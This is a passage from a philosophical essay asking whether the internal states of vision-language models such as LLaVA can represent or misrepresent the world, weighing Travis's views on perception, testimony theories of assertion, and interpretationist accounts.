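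The remaining option is to give up Availability, as Burge does, because he thinks it demands too much intellectual sophistication from perceivers. As the discussion of perceptual constancies showed, he derives accuracy conditions from how vision works, and perceivers don't have to recognise them. This seems the best reply, but if I cannot tell what my experience represents, it is unclear how its content could give me a reason to believe anything. Burge may accept this consequence, since he does not think conscious awareness is essential to perceptual representation.

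The argument from looks is therefore strongest against philosophers who think experience conveys a message that we can accept or reject, but it is not conclusive even against them. Wilson points out that Travis also has to explain how judgements get their content. If he explains this by people's capacity to tell lemons from other things, representationalists could say that people already use this capacity in experience.

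### Seeing as a relation to the thing seen

Naive realists say that perceiving is a relation between a perceiver and the thing perceived, rather than a kind of representation. When someone sees a horse, the horse itself is part of what makes the experience what it is, so they could not have had that same experience without the horse. John Campbell adds a third term to the relation, the standpoint from which the perceiver sees the object. Some philosophers who hold this kind of view accept that experiences also have representational content, but think that this content explains nothing further.

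Illusions and hallucinations are the obvious difficulty for this view. Travis imagines three cases in which Sid, sitting at a café, sees Penélope Cruz, sees a perfect double of her, or hallucinates. Sid could not tell these experiences apart. Burge argues that all three have the same representational content, because perceptual psychology assumes that the same input to a visual system in the same prior condition leads to the same kind of perceptual state. Disjunctivists, including Travis, deny that the experiences share any such content. In their view, Sid is aware of Cruz herself only in the first case.

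Brewer's account of looks helps naive realists explain some illusions. A white wall in blue light looks blue because, in that light, it is visibly similar to blue things. A mistake occurs only if someone concludes that the wall is blue. Hallucinations are harder to explain this way because there is no object to resemble anything.

Naive realism does not transfer easily to vision models. A network with fixed weights, run in the same way, computes the same internal states from the same pixel values, whether the image shows a real horse, a perfect model of a horse or a computer-generated scene. The network therefore has the common factor that disjunctivists deny in Sid's case. We could still say that the state puts the network in touch with a real horse in one case and not in the others, but the difference would lie in where the image came from. Travis's claim that nothing is represented to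 the perceiver does not depend on naive realism, so whether it applies to networks is a separate question.

### Which conditions an internal state could meet

Wilson notes that Travis is arguing about conscious experience and that Travis allows for weaker kinds of representation. For example, tree rings represent a tree's age in a sense that Wilson calls effect-representation. Travis also allows for representations in sub-personal processing, which happens in a part of a person, such as the visual cortex, and whose contents need not appear in the person's experience. These representations can misrepresent. If an electrode puts part of the visual cortex into a state that normally has a certain cause in the outside world, a scientist may say that the state misrepresents what is there.

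An internal state of a vision model is much more like a state of the visual cortex than like a conscious experience, so Travis's argument does not directly refute talk of representation in networks. But it does raise the question of how much such talk borrows from the ordinary idea of experience. We can ask this about each of his four conditions, using the horse pattern H as an example.

If training can give internal states functions, H would have accuracy conditions. H could then meet Objectivity, which on Wilson's broad reading requires nothing more.

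Face Value requires H to have one particular content, which a theory of function might supply. It also requires something that can accept or reject that content. In LLaVA, each layer adds new numbers to the vectors it receives, and it is not obvious that addition can amount to accepting or rejecting anything. Experiments could help settle whether one part of a model can discount what another part passes on.

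It is unclear who or what H would represent things to, and so whether H could meet Givenness. If the perceiver is the language model, the vectors from the vision encoder are in a sense given to it. If the perceiver is the whole model, the encoder is part of it, and producing H is one step in its own processing. That step is hardly a judgement by the model, but it does not represent anything to the model either.

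Availability would be the hardest condition to meet. The model would have to grasp, because of H, what it would be for there to be a horse. Researchers can use a probe to find that H correlates with horses, but that makes the content available to them, not to the model. The model may produce the word "horse" whenever H occurs, which could be evidence that it has some grasp of what H is about. But Travis would probably compare the word to Arvo's judgement, and Availability requires that the content be recognisable from the experience alone.

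So an internal state might well be inaccurate without meeting the other conditions, as in the electrode example. We would then have reason to say that a model that produces H for a cow misrepresents the cow, but no reason to say that it seems to see a horse and accepts what it sees.

The argument from looks has a close parallel in networks, since many different pictures can produce H, just as many different things can look like a lemon. This resembles the disjunction problem, but an answer based on function would not satisfy Travis, because H itself need not carry any information about its training history to the rest of the model.

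We can construct a version of Arvo's case with LLaVA. Suppose two users give it the same close-up of a yellow object, and one asks which fruit it is while the other asks which kind of soap it is. The image comes before the question, so the vectors at the image positions are identical in both cases. If the first answer is "a lemon" and the second is "lemon soap", the difference must arise later. We might naturally compare the image vectors to the look of the object and the answer to Arvo's judgement.

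The comparison is less neat if we change the picture instead of the question. When the same object is on a chemist's shelf, attention in the vision encoder mixes information about the shelf into the vectors for the object. How the encoder uses that information depends on its training, which may have included many pictures of soap on shelves. The encoder therefore already uses something like Arvo's background knowledge, and there may be no layer where the look ends and the interpretation begins. Travis's distinction requires such a boundary, at least in principle, so it is hard to apply to a network's individual internal states.

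### Deep learning without representations

Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023), in *An Alternative to Cognitivism*, go further than Travis and propose an account of neural networks without internal representations. They argue against cognitivism, the view that thinking consists of operations on symbols that stand for things in the world. They trace this view to the Turing machine, an abstract model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The machine's builder decides what a 1 on the tape means. Nobody decides what the inner parts of a neural network mean, but the network still learns its task, so cognitivists conclude that it must have learned symbols of its own. Beckmann and colleagues think this conclusion comes from a philosophical picture of the mind and has little technical support.

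Beckmann and colleagues consider the objection that engineers often take the activations from a late layer of one network, use them as the input for another task, and call them representations. They reply that such a set of activations corresponds to one particular image, not to a general property like being a horse, and that even this correspondence is not one-to-one, because infinitely many inputs can produce the same activations. They conclude that the activations are representations only "for the scientist", who has chosen to use them that way.

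Instead of cognitivism, they draw on phenomenology, a philosophical tradition that describes how the world appears in experience and sets aside whether anything exists outside it. Maurice Merleau-Ponty, one of its main figures, thought that once a blind man is used to his cane, he simply feels things at its tip. A cognitivist might say that the man works out the cane's position from the pressure on his hand, and then the object's shape from the cane's position. On Merleau-Ponty's account, he no longer has to do this. His past experience has become a habit, so he doesn't need to consult a stored record of it.

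Beckmann and colleagues compare training a network to acquiring such a habit. Training changes the network's weights instead of storing each example separately, and the weights as a whole shape the network's response to every new picture. Merleau-Ponty describes perception as a search for the best grip on the world, and they suggest that training gives a network an artificial grip on its data.

Beckmann and colleagues' most detailed example is RotNet, a network that learned to tell whether a photograph was rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Maps of its activations show that it relies heavily on faces. They compare this to the psychologist Max Wertheimer's experiment in which a person looked at a room through a mirror that tilted it by 45 degrees. After a few minutes, the room suddenly looked upright. Merleau-Ponty thought that familiar objects, particularly faces, served as anchors for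 the change. On this account, the network and the person have learned to orient a scene in a similar way, and neither has to translate it into symbols first.

Beckmann and colleagues treat imagination in a similar way. DeepDream starts from random noise and adjusts it to maximise an image-recognition network's response for a label such as "dog". The resulting picture was not stored anywhere in the network. Jean-Paul Sartre likewise denied that a mental image is a copy kept in the mind, and observed that people can imagine the Pantheon without being able to count its columns. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that we imagine something red by reusing the process that recognises red things, so we do not have to look up a symbol for red.

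### Objections to the account

The argument against symbols does not rule out the kinds of representation that philosophers have mostly defended for networks. Neander and Shea do not require a representation to be a symbol that the system manipulates according to rules. On their theories, H could misrepresent a cow even if it were spread over thousands of numbers and we could not break the network's processing into steps. Beckmann and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that cognitivism's distinctive claim is about operations on symbols, and that representation in a looser sense is relatively uncontroversial.

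The point about infinitely many inputs is also weaker than it seems. Many slightly different cities would fit the same map, but the map still represents a city and can show a bridge in the wrong place. A state that was the same for many pictures of horses would be better suited to representing the general property of being a horse than a state from which we could recover every pixel.

RotNet can be described either way. If it uses the position of a face to work out how far someone has rotated a photograph, it is natural to say that some of its states represent which way up the face is. Beckmann and colleagues say that a network trained only on upright faces would fail if the faces were turned around. On their account, the network would fail because it handles unfamiliar data poorly, so it can go wrong without any of its states being false. This gives a standard for judging the whole network's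 performance, but it does not help identify which internal state caused the failure.

Beckmann and colleagues argue that individual neurons that respond strongly to a particular concept may also do other things, and that parts of a network can have particular roles without representing anything. The second point is reasonable, but a part whose role is to respond to horses and pass this on to later layers could still represent horses. They also admit that networks lack much of what matters to Merleau-Ponty, including a body and a language shared with other people.

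The proposal became more cautious before publication. The preprint, *Rejecting Cognitivism*, rejected the cognitivist interpretation of deep learning, whereas the published version offers an alternative and says that other approaches may also be valid. It says researchers might choose case by case, using the new framework for cases like learning to drive or play chess and the older one for perceiving a wavelength of light.

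### What two of its authors have argued since

Inês Hipólito has continued to argue against representations in the brain. *Representation Crisis* (Hipólito 2024) comments on a study by Luis Favela and Edouard Machery, who found that psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers were uncertain about which kinds of brain activity involve representations. She takes this as support for the view that mental representation is a skill that a whole person acquires within a culture. But researchers can be unsure how to apply a word even when it applies to something. Her commentary is about brains, though on her view it is hard to see how a network could have representations without participating in a culture.

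Pierre Beckmann has moved in the other direction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz 2025) describes features, which are directions in the space of a model's activations, as internal representations that work in some ways like human concepts. Its main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was active for pictures of the bridge and for descriptions of it in several languages, and it reached its highest values only when the input involved the bridge.

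Beckmann and Queloz do not think this correlation is enough to make the feature a representation. They think the feature must also help cause the model's behaviour, and the model must use it in a way that explains the model's success. Templeton and colleagues tested whether the feature affects behaviour by fixing it at ten times its normal maximum. When Claude was then asked about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

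Beckmann and Queloz also argue that a model can apply a feature incorrectly. On one theory, it can do so if other people can assess the model's use of the feature as correct or incorrect. On another, the function the feature acquires in training sets the standard for correct use. This is a clear change from the 2023 paper, which denied that networks rely on operations on internal representations.

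But it does not make Beckmann a cognitivist in the earlier sense. Beckmann and Queloz stress that language models use many mechanisms at once, with little central control. To add 36 and 59, for example, Claude 3.5 combines a rough estimate of about 92 with separate calculations of the sum's last digit. This is quite unlike a single procedure that works through a series of symbols.

Travis's argument is compatible with saying that the altered bridge feature misrepresented Claude's situation. The researchers put the model into a state that normally has a different cause, much as a scientist might by stimulating the visual cortex with an electrode. But the feature would have a face value only if Claude could recognise what it represented and decline to accept it.

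## The view that internal states are reports

Travis doubts that experience represents anything to a perceiver before the perceiver has judged. In a vision-language model, however, one part might represent things to another. The language model never receives the pixels, so it depends on the vision encoder's vectors for whatever it gets from a photograph, much as jurors depend on a witness to an event they didn't see. If the encoder responds to a horse with vectors of a kind that normally occurs with cows, the model will probably answer "A cow", and we might blame the encoder as we would blame a witness who had misidentified the animal.

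The comparison with testimony is worth taking seriously, partly because the encoder and the language model are separate networks, which in LLaVA come from different developers. The language model can also get information about the scene from the user. If the user types, "This is the cow I bought last week," and the encoder's output conflicts with that, the model has to produce one answer from both, as a jury does when witnesses disagree. The comparison also separates two kinds of failure, since a witness can give false testimony, which the jury may reject, and a jury can misunderstand true testimony.

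The view that internal states are reports best fits the output of a vision encoder. Once the encoder's vectors enter the language model, each layer adds to them, and it is hard to see why layer 12 would be reporting to layer 13 rather than doing an earlier part of the same calculation. Models that take in raw image patches have no separate encoder to do the reporting.

### Reid on the testimony of the senses

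The philosopher Thomas Reid compared perception with testimony in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764). When you press your hand against a table, you have a sensation that is nothing like hardness, yet it immediately makes you believe the table is hard. Reid thought the sensation works as a sign, like a word. We understand some signs by nature and learn others as we learn a language, such as the sound of a passing coach. We don't have to reason from the sign to the thing in either case. Children likewise believe what people tell them before they have any evidence that people are reliable.

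In *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), Reid argued that when we believe testimony, we rely on the authority of the person who testifies, but there is no such person when we believe our senses. He claimed that signs produce belief in similar ways in both cases, but he did not think that the senses are speakers.

Reid also discusses a man who accepts a counterfeit guinea and complains that his senses deceived him. Reid replies that the man's senses testified only to the coin's colour, shape and stamp, and were right about all of them. The man himself concluded that the coin was genuine. Like Travis, Reid attributes the error to judgement. But Reid does this by limiting what the senses testify to, whereas Travis denies that they testify at all.

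An encoder's vectors could be signs in Reid's sense, because a pattern of numbers is nothing like a horse, yet training has linked the pattern to the word "horse". But we can't tell from the analogy with testimony whether the pattern signifies a horse or only a dark, four-legged shape, so the disjunction problem remains.

### What assertion requires

A false report is normally a false assertion. *The definition of assertion* (Marsili) examines an influential view that to assert something is to commit oneself to its truth. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) discusses several other requirements that philosophers have proposed. One is that speakers understand what they are saying. This isn't enough, because someone who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone understands the sentence without asserting it. Many accounts therefore also require certain mental states.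 Liars assert things they don't believe, but they can do so only because they are capable of believing or disbelieving them. Ants that happen to spell out a sentence in the sand assert nothing, because they don't intend to say anything.

Paul Grice required the speaker to intend the hearer to believe something, to recognise that intention, and to form the belief partly because of that recognition. Other philosophers define assertion by its norms. They disagree about whether we should assert only what we know, what we believe, what we have good grounds for or what is true, but many agree that only someone subject to some such norm can make an assertion.

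Whether a chatbot's answers meet these requirements is controversial. Williams and Bayne call current chatbots "proto-asserters" and compare them to a toddler who answers "Zoo!" when asked what she did today. The toddler partially meets some of the requirements for assertion. A chatbot can defend a claim, withdraw it when corrected, and switch from stating facts to telling a story. Marsili similarly argues that artificial utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees.

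It is much harder to find even partial assertion in a vision encoder. Frege and Peirce separated a content from what someone does with it, such as asserting or supposing it. An encoder processes every image in the same way, whether it is a news photograph, a still from a cartoon or a picture that the user introduces with "Suppose you saw this". A defender of the view could reply that the encoder is always asserting, but could just as well say that it is always supposing, since nothing in the encoder distinguishes the two.

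Using reports to explain how internal states have content in general also leads to a regress. A report informs only a hearer who can understand it. If the language model understands the encoder's vectors because its early layers report to its later ones, then the later layers have to understand those reports, and so on. Some states must therefore have content without anything reporting it. A witness's testimony likewise depends on her having seen and remembered the horse, and we don't usually think of seeing or remembering as further testimony.

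### Butlin and Viebahn's two requirements

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an entity can make assertions only if it produces outputs with descriptive functions and the agents it interacts with can sanction it.

An output has a descriptive function if it is supposed to be true or informative. Butlin and Viebahn deny that the outputs of language models without fine-tuning have this function. Those outputs may be supposed only to be statistically probable. Fine-tuning a model for correctness, or for "groundedness" (roughly, support from evidence), may give its outputs a descriptive function.

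The requirement of sanction comes from the idea that assertion is a social practice with norms. As Williams and Bayne explain, Butlin and Viebahn think sanction is possible only if other agents keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. To show why the speaker's interests matter, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that people can press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People track the thermometer's credibility and it responds, but it is implausible that they are sanctioning it or that its readings are assertions.

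Suppose LLaVA answers "A cow" when shown the horse. Its developers fine-tuned it on pictures with questions and reference answers, so its answers plausibly have the function of describing the picture. Users can also track its credibility, for example by learning not to trust it about animals at dusk. But LLaVA-1.5 learned from fixed answers and its weights no longer change, so it is not sensitive to what users think of it, as the requirement demands it to be. Models that learn from human ratings come closer to meeting the requirement, and Butlin and Viebahn allow that some chatbots may be sensitive in the right way. But they argue that a model would probably have to be conscious or care about something to be worse off for losing credibility, and that there is little reason to attribute either to current models. On their account, "A cow" is a false description but not a false assertion.

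The encoder's output does worse on both requirements. CLIP's developers set no training target for the vector at a single patch, and LLaVA's developers kept CLIP's weights fixed while they trained the connecting network and the language model. So the encoder was never trained to describe a patch to a language model. The connecting network was trained later to convert the encoder's vectors into input the language model could use.

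Other developers train the encoder together with the language model, which gives the encoder's vectors the function of helping to produce correct answers. But something can help to produce a description without describing anything, as a witness's glasses do when they help her to describe the road. To show that a vector has a descriptive function, we would need a further argument that it has the function of indicating horses. Theories based on training try to provide that argument, which would show that the vector is a representation whether or not it is also a report.

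As for sanction, the language model might learn in training to give more or less weight to the encoder's vectors, which is a little like tracking credibility. But LLaVA's encoder cannot respond to this, because its weights stay fixed and it receives no information from the language model. The encoder is also no worse off if later layers ignore its vectors.

Williams and Bayne do not think that lacking an interest in credibility rules out assertion entirely, since losing credibility isn't bad for toddlers in any robust sense either. They exclude the recalibrating thermometer because it cannot defend or explain its readings, has no contrasting ways of using language, and does not understand its outputs in any robust sense. The same reasons apply to the encoder, so we can deny that it asserts anything without deciding whether assertion requires interests.

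### Speaking on someone else's behalf

Perhaps the encoder makes assertions only as a proxy for people. Williams and Bayne describe a case from the philosopher Philip Nickel, in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She does the talking, but he is ultimately responsible for what she says. A police department might similarly endorse in advance whatever fines an automated system issues.

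Butlin and Viebahn distinguish two kinds of proxy. Someone who reads out a script only conveys another person's assertion. A delegate with more freedom makes their own assertions about what the other person believes, and so has to meet the usual requirements for assertion. Both kinds of proxy need another person who makes the assertion or holds the belief. Nobody at the company that developed CLIP believed anything about this particular horse or decided what the vector for its flank should mean, so nobody could have endorsed that meaning in advance.

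*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) argues that the "assertions" of machines can justify belief or action only where people accept responsibility for them. A company could accept responsibility for its model's answers. It could also guarantee that its encoder works well, but that wouldn't make each of the encoder's states a claim by the company, just as guaranteeing a camera lens doesn't make each image a claim by the manufacturer.

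### Cooperation between speaker and hearer

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that language models cannot make assertions because they are not cooperative speakers. The argument starts from cases where assertion works well as a way of passing on knowledge. In these cases, speakers have what Almotahari calls discursive respect for their hearers, which means they are disposed to give the hearer's conversational goal its proper weight when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. For example, if you ask me which animal is in the field because you are about to open the gate, I should tell you clearly what I know.

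Almotahari then argues that language models lack this respect. In a cooperative activity, we owe respect to anyone who respects us, since otherwise we would benefit from their efforts without contributing our share. If a language model had discursive respect for its users, they would therefore owe it respect in return. Almotahari maintains that users owe it no such respect, and concludes that it has none for them. Since asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge cooperatively, the model cannot assert.

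One might object that what matters is whether an output reliably results from an informed state, whatever we call that state. Freiman and Miller's *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2020) questions whether only people can testify, and Almotahari discusses its example of an airport announcement. The announcement seems to have the same function, and listeners seem to learn from it in the same way, whether an employee makes it or a computer plays the same words over the same loudspeaker. So if the employee's announcement is an assertion, one might think the computer's is too. Almotahari answers that passing on knowledge without cooperation is fundamentally different from passing it on with cooperation, even if the words are identical.

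The weakest part of Almotahari's argument is the step from what we owe a model to what the model is like. A critic could say that models do take users' goals into account and that we therefore owe them something, or that being disposed to do this creates no obligation unless the speaker can benefit from our respect. The argument uses a moral judgement to settle a question about how models work, and people who disagree about how they work are likely to reject the moral judgement too.

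We can reach the same conclusion about an encoder like LLaVA's without discussing what we owe it. The encoder never receives the user's question, so it cannot take the user's goal into account. The language model can give a different answer to each question, which at least looks like cooperation.

### Whether instruments can testify

The argument so far rests on the assumption that instruments and witnesses are different kinds of source. The philosopher Ernest Sosa argued in 2006 that knowledge from testimony is a form of knowledge from instruments. According to Freiman and Miller, he thought that both sources give us knowledge by regularly indicating the truth, and that language is a kind of instrument. People rely on what others tell them much as they rely on a satellite navigation device without knowing how it works.

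Freiman and Miller object that testimony is not generally reliable, because people assert many false things, and that no instrument is perfectly reliable either. Even the best atomic clocks run at slightly different rates, so the International Bureau of Weights and Measures has to combine them in a weighted average. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, has a good reply to the point about clocks. Someone who sees a clock showing 1:55:06 usually comes to believe only that it is about 1:55, and a tiny error in the clock doesn't make this belief unjustified.

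In his 2014 reply to Sosa, Stephen Wright argued that speakers know things and instruments do not, so we can coherently take some attitudes towards testimony that we cannot take towards an instrument's output. Trust is plausibly one of these attitudes. Freiman (2024) explains in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* that many philosophers follow Annette Baier in thinking that people can betray our trust, while artefacts can only disappoint us.

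The comparison with a witness fits an encoder no better than it fits a thermometer, whether Sosa or Wright is right. If Sosa is right, both could be sources of the same general kind as a witness, and the view that internal states are reports would no longer differ from the view that they are like instrument readings. Sosa's theory may well be a good description of what happens inside a network, since the only thing about the encoder that affects the answers is how well its vectors correspond to the picture. If Wright is right, the encoder belongs with the thermometer rather than the witness.

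Freiman thinks that beliefs we get from conversational systems fit neither category well, because such systems are not people but, unlike a fuel gauge, they produce sentences. He first proposed a third category, "technology-based beliefs", and then a concept of "AI-testimony" with three conditions. The content must be propositional, meaning that it has the form of a complete claim. The system must generate and deliver it with no other human directly involved. And the recipient must perceive it as similar to what a human would produce. LLaVA's answers could meet all three conditions. An encoder's vectors do not qualify even as AI-testimony. They meet the second condition, but nobody would perceive 1,024 numbers as similar to human speech, and it is far from obvious that the numbers express a complete claim.

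Iizuka suggests classifying beliefs by how the recipient treats an output instead of by what produced it. We treat the source as a testifier if we take its output at face value, and as an instrument if we interpret the output, as we do when we round off a clock's reading. We can therefore treat a person as an instrument, as when we take a friend's boast as evidence that he is nervous.

Iizuka also shows how a careful recipient can learn from an unreliable source. Let *a* be the probability that an output is true, and *b* the probability that the recipient correctly recognises a true output as true or a false one as false. If the recipient believes only the outputs that seem true, then

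P(output is true, given that the recipient believes it) = *ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))

If a source is right 60% of the time and a recipient correctly accepts or rejects its outputs 90% of the time, about 93% of the resulting beliefs are true. A language model might similarly produce better answers than its encoder's reliability would suggest, by giving less weight to vectors that do not fit the rest of the scene. This would not make the vectors reports, because a computer can discard implausible thermometer readings in the same way. The calculation also treats each output as either true or false from the start, so we cannot use it to show that vectors are true or false.

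In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2025) examines how people treat AI systems, using a distinction that Miranda Fricker took from Edward Craig between informants and mere sources of information. A thermometer is a mere source, so we check whether it is calibrated but don't ask whether it is honest. We challenge informants, accept corrections from them and get annoyed if they are evasive. Petruzella observes that people commonly treat chatbots as informants in these ways, but stop when a chatbot describes its own inner states, and argues that this is inconsistent whether or not the descriptions deserve to be believed.

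The way people handle an encoder's errors counts against treating its internal states as reports. Users dispute a model's answers rather than its vectors. Researchers who suspect that an encoder confuses horses with cows measure how often it does so and may retrain it, much as they would test and recalibrate a thermometer. This evidence is not conclusive, because people sometimes treat a device as an informant when it isn't one, as when drivers shout at navigation devices.

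### Retraining the encoder

If developers retrain an encoder every time its vectors lead to a wrong answer, the retraining might look like sanction, because the encoder's errors have consequences for it and its later behaviour improves.

By Butlin and Viebahn's standard, the encoder is like the self-cleaning thermometer. The developers track its performance, and retraining changes it in response to their assessment. But retraining is not bad for the encoder, any more than cleaning is bad for the thermometer.

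Retraining also differs from sanction in what it corrects. A court that penalises a witness for perjury has to establish that her statement was false, whereas retraining responds to the model's final answer. Suppose the encoder produces a horse state for a picture of a horse, but the model answers "A cow" because the user has mentioned milking. Retraining may then change the encoder even though its state was correct. If the encoder instead produces a cow state and the model still answers "A horse" because the user has mentioned a saddle, the developers have no wrong answer to correct. Across many pictures, these mismatches may largely cancel out, and the encoder's states may acquire the function of indicating particular animals. Repeated correction can therefore support the claim that a state misrepresents a horse, but the representational view already describes this kind of error, which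 can occur without anyone making a false report.

### A thermometer with a loudspeaker

Suppose someone wires a loudspeaker to the thermometer on the sunny wall, and a recorded voice announces, "It is 25 degrees," when the air is at 18. Philosophers disagree about how to classify the announcement. Freiman and Miller use the term "quasi-testimony" for machine outputs that designers have made to resemble testimony and that meet a suitable norm. Williams and Bayne report that the term extends to loudspeaker announcements and even the date stamps on photographs. They also mention that, according to Chirag Arora, talking thermometers make proxy assertions. Elizabeth Fricker calls automated announcements "fake testimony", but she accepts that someone who learns that an airport announcement is automated can still have good reason to believe it.

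With the loudspeaker, there is now a false sentence, but the error has the same cause as before and the same remedy, which is to move the thermometer into the shade. The manufacturer or the owner is still responsible for the error, if anyone is.

If the owner disconnects the loudspeaker and sends the same electrical signal to a heating system, the signal doesn't change. It would be odd to say that the signal was testimony only while the loudspeaker was attached. CLIP's vectors can likewise help to generate an answer in LLaVA or to sort photographs in a search engine that never produces a sentence. The vectors don't become a report just because a language model later turns them into words.

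### What remains without a speaker

The language model still depends on the encoder for information it cannot get from the pixels itself, as jurors depend on a witness. This dependence can also vary with how informative the source is, as it seemed to in Chen and colleagues' encoder-free model, where attention to the image rose during training. We can tell whether a wrong answer came from a misleading input or whether later layers processed a good input wrongly.

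Animal signals have these features too, and Almotahari mentions them as a possible model for how language models pass on knowledge. A bird's alarm call can go wrong when there is no hawk, even though the bird has promised nothing. Ruth Millikan's theory of representation covers such signals, which one system produces and another has adapted to use. Treating internal states as signals of this kind is probably the most defensible form of the view that they are reports. It applies most easily when an encoder and a language model learn together, and less easily to LLaVA, where only the connecting network and the language model adapted. But on this theory a signal's function determines whether it is wrong, so the view becomes a version of the representational one.

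Other features of testimony also require a speaker. An encoder can mislead, but it cannot lie, because it has no beliefs to conceal. Coady requires a testifier to address someone who needs evidence on an open question, and an encoder does not do this. A witness who turns out to be wrong can explain herself or withdraw her statement, and she owes this to the people she told. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* describes such commitments as directed and interpersonal. The encoder has made no commitment to the language model, and the language model could not hold it to one.

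It can still be useful to talk about an encoder as if it were a witness. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that people learn from chatbots through make-believe in which the chatbot is a speaker. Researchers could use the same make-believe to describe what each part of a network passes to the others. If a horse triggers the network's cow state, that state is a false report within the make-believe. Whatever actually makes the state wrong has to come from the function it acquired in training or, as with the thermometer, from the people who use it.

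## The view that the interpreter supplies the content

On one view, when a network's internal state seems wrong, the error lies only in how people read it. The state carries information much as a tree's rings carry information about its age, and any claim about the world comes from whoever decodes it. For example, a researcher who knows that pictures of horses usually produce the pattern H may conclude from H that a new picture shows a horse. If the picture shows a cow at dusk, the researcher's rule "H means horse" has failed. A researcher using the rule "H means horse or cow in poor light" would find no error.

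People often read states for purposes unrelated to what the states do. Baker and colleagues mention that scientists use blood oxygen levels in a brain area as a sign of neural activity there. Engineers could also use a recording of someone's brain activity to log her in, whatever she was thinking about at the time. If the login system rejected her, it would be mistaken about who she was, but her brain activity would not be.

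### Information, usable information and use

Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels at which researchers talk about representation. They don't rank the levels, because each suits different research, but the interpreter plays a much larger role at the first level than at the third.

At the first level, a state represents anything it carries information about. For example, some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Such a cell represents an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, all at once. This leaves no room for misrepresentation, as the example of the prism glasses showed. The flip is perfectly regular, so anyone who knew about it could work out an object's real position from the wearer's brain activity. The wearer's visual states therefore still carry information about that position, which is all that representation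 requires at this level.

The second level also requires the information to be useful for the system's goals, in a format the system could use, or both. The signals leaving the retina, for example, contain enough information to identify an object, but the brain must process them heavily before it can use that information. Either requirement makes errors possible. Suppose a brain area responds the same way to faces and to electrical sockets that look like faces. At the first level, it represents "face or face-like socket" and is right about both. If we assume that its task is to find other people, its response to the socket is a mistake. If we assume instead that the rest of the brain can extract information only by a weighted sum of the area's activity, any socket that the best such sum classifies as a face counts as misrepresented, even if a more complicated calculation would get it right.

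Both standards depend on the researcher's assumptions, and Baker and colleagues accept that the second level cannot settle disagreements about what a system's task is. If LLaVA's task is to name animals, H is in error when it occurs in response to a cow. If its task is to predict captions by writers who make the same mistake, H may be what the task requires. Someone who thinks interpreters supply content can therefore accept everything at this level.

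At the third level, the state must affect what the system does. When a person or a robot grasps at something that isn't there, researchers can look for an internal state that had the effect it normally has when an object is within reach. They can also find that a system has misused a good state. The visual system of someone wearing prism glasses preserves usable information about where things are, but its connection to the arm is wrong for the new situation.

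### Making sense of the whole system

Interpretationism also connects content with interpretation, but not with any particular reader. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) defines it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The best explanation may be one that nobody has thought of, so a system could have beliefs that nobody has ever attributed to it. The view does not require consciousness or intelligence, so it also allows very simple creatures to have beliefs.

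Donald Davidson and David Lewis described how such an interpretation, which they called "radical interpretation", might proceed. In Lewis's 1974 version, we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, and from that alone we have to work out what he believes, wants and means. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains that Davidson restricted the interpreter to Karl's behaviour, whereas Lewis also allowed facts about what goes on inside him. Chalmers proposes a version for AI systems, in which the interpreter starts with a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with any relevant facts about its surroundings, and tries to work out what the network believes and wants. He is willing to use "believes" and "wants" loosely, so that even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees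 and have the goal of 70.

For LLaVA, an interpreter might start by guessing that H means that there is a horse. If the guess is right, then when H occurs, the model should answer "A horse", answer yes when asked whether the animal could wear a saddle, and call the small animal beside it a foal. When the model does something else, the interpreter has to decide whether the model or the guess is wrong. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter should prefer interpretations on which the subject is mostly right.

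Charity seems to bring back the disjunction problem, because H would be right more often if it meant "horse or cow in poor light". But the interpreter also has to make sense of the model's answers. If H meant only that, it would not justify the answer "A horse" when the model is shown a cow at dusk, so the new interpretation would move the mistake from H to the step between H and the answer. An interpreter who considers the whole system therefore has less reason to excuse every error, but may also have no reason to locate the error in H rather than in the next step.

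Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, give individual states even less weight. They argue that we should attribute beliefs and desires by studying how the whole system behaves in different circumstances, with interpretability tools in a supporting role. For example, people who merely accept a claim for practical purposes may act just like people who believe it until the stakes change, and current probes are too coarse to detect the difference. On this approach, LLaVA's behaviour might show that it takes the picture to be of a cow, but this would not imply that the vector at the horse's flank was false.

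### Too many interpretations

A long-standing objection to interpreting physical systems in this way is that too many interpretations fit. Early theories of computation held that a physical system runs a program if we can map the system's states onto the program's states so that the steps correspond. Critics replied that with enough ingenuity we could find such a mapping for almost anything. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, therefore require the two to correspond under changes as well:

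translation of (the network's states after a change) = the program's states after the translated change

Suppose we interpret a network as running a program that first decides whether there is a horse and then chooses a word. If we change the state that supposedly stands for "horse", the network should do whatever the program does when we change its decision.

This requirement excludes very little if the translation can be as complicated as we like. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that a translation exists between any network that performs a task and any program for that task, under fairly weak assumptions. One is that each layer keeps different inputs distinct.

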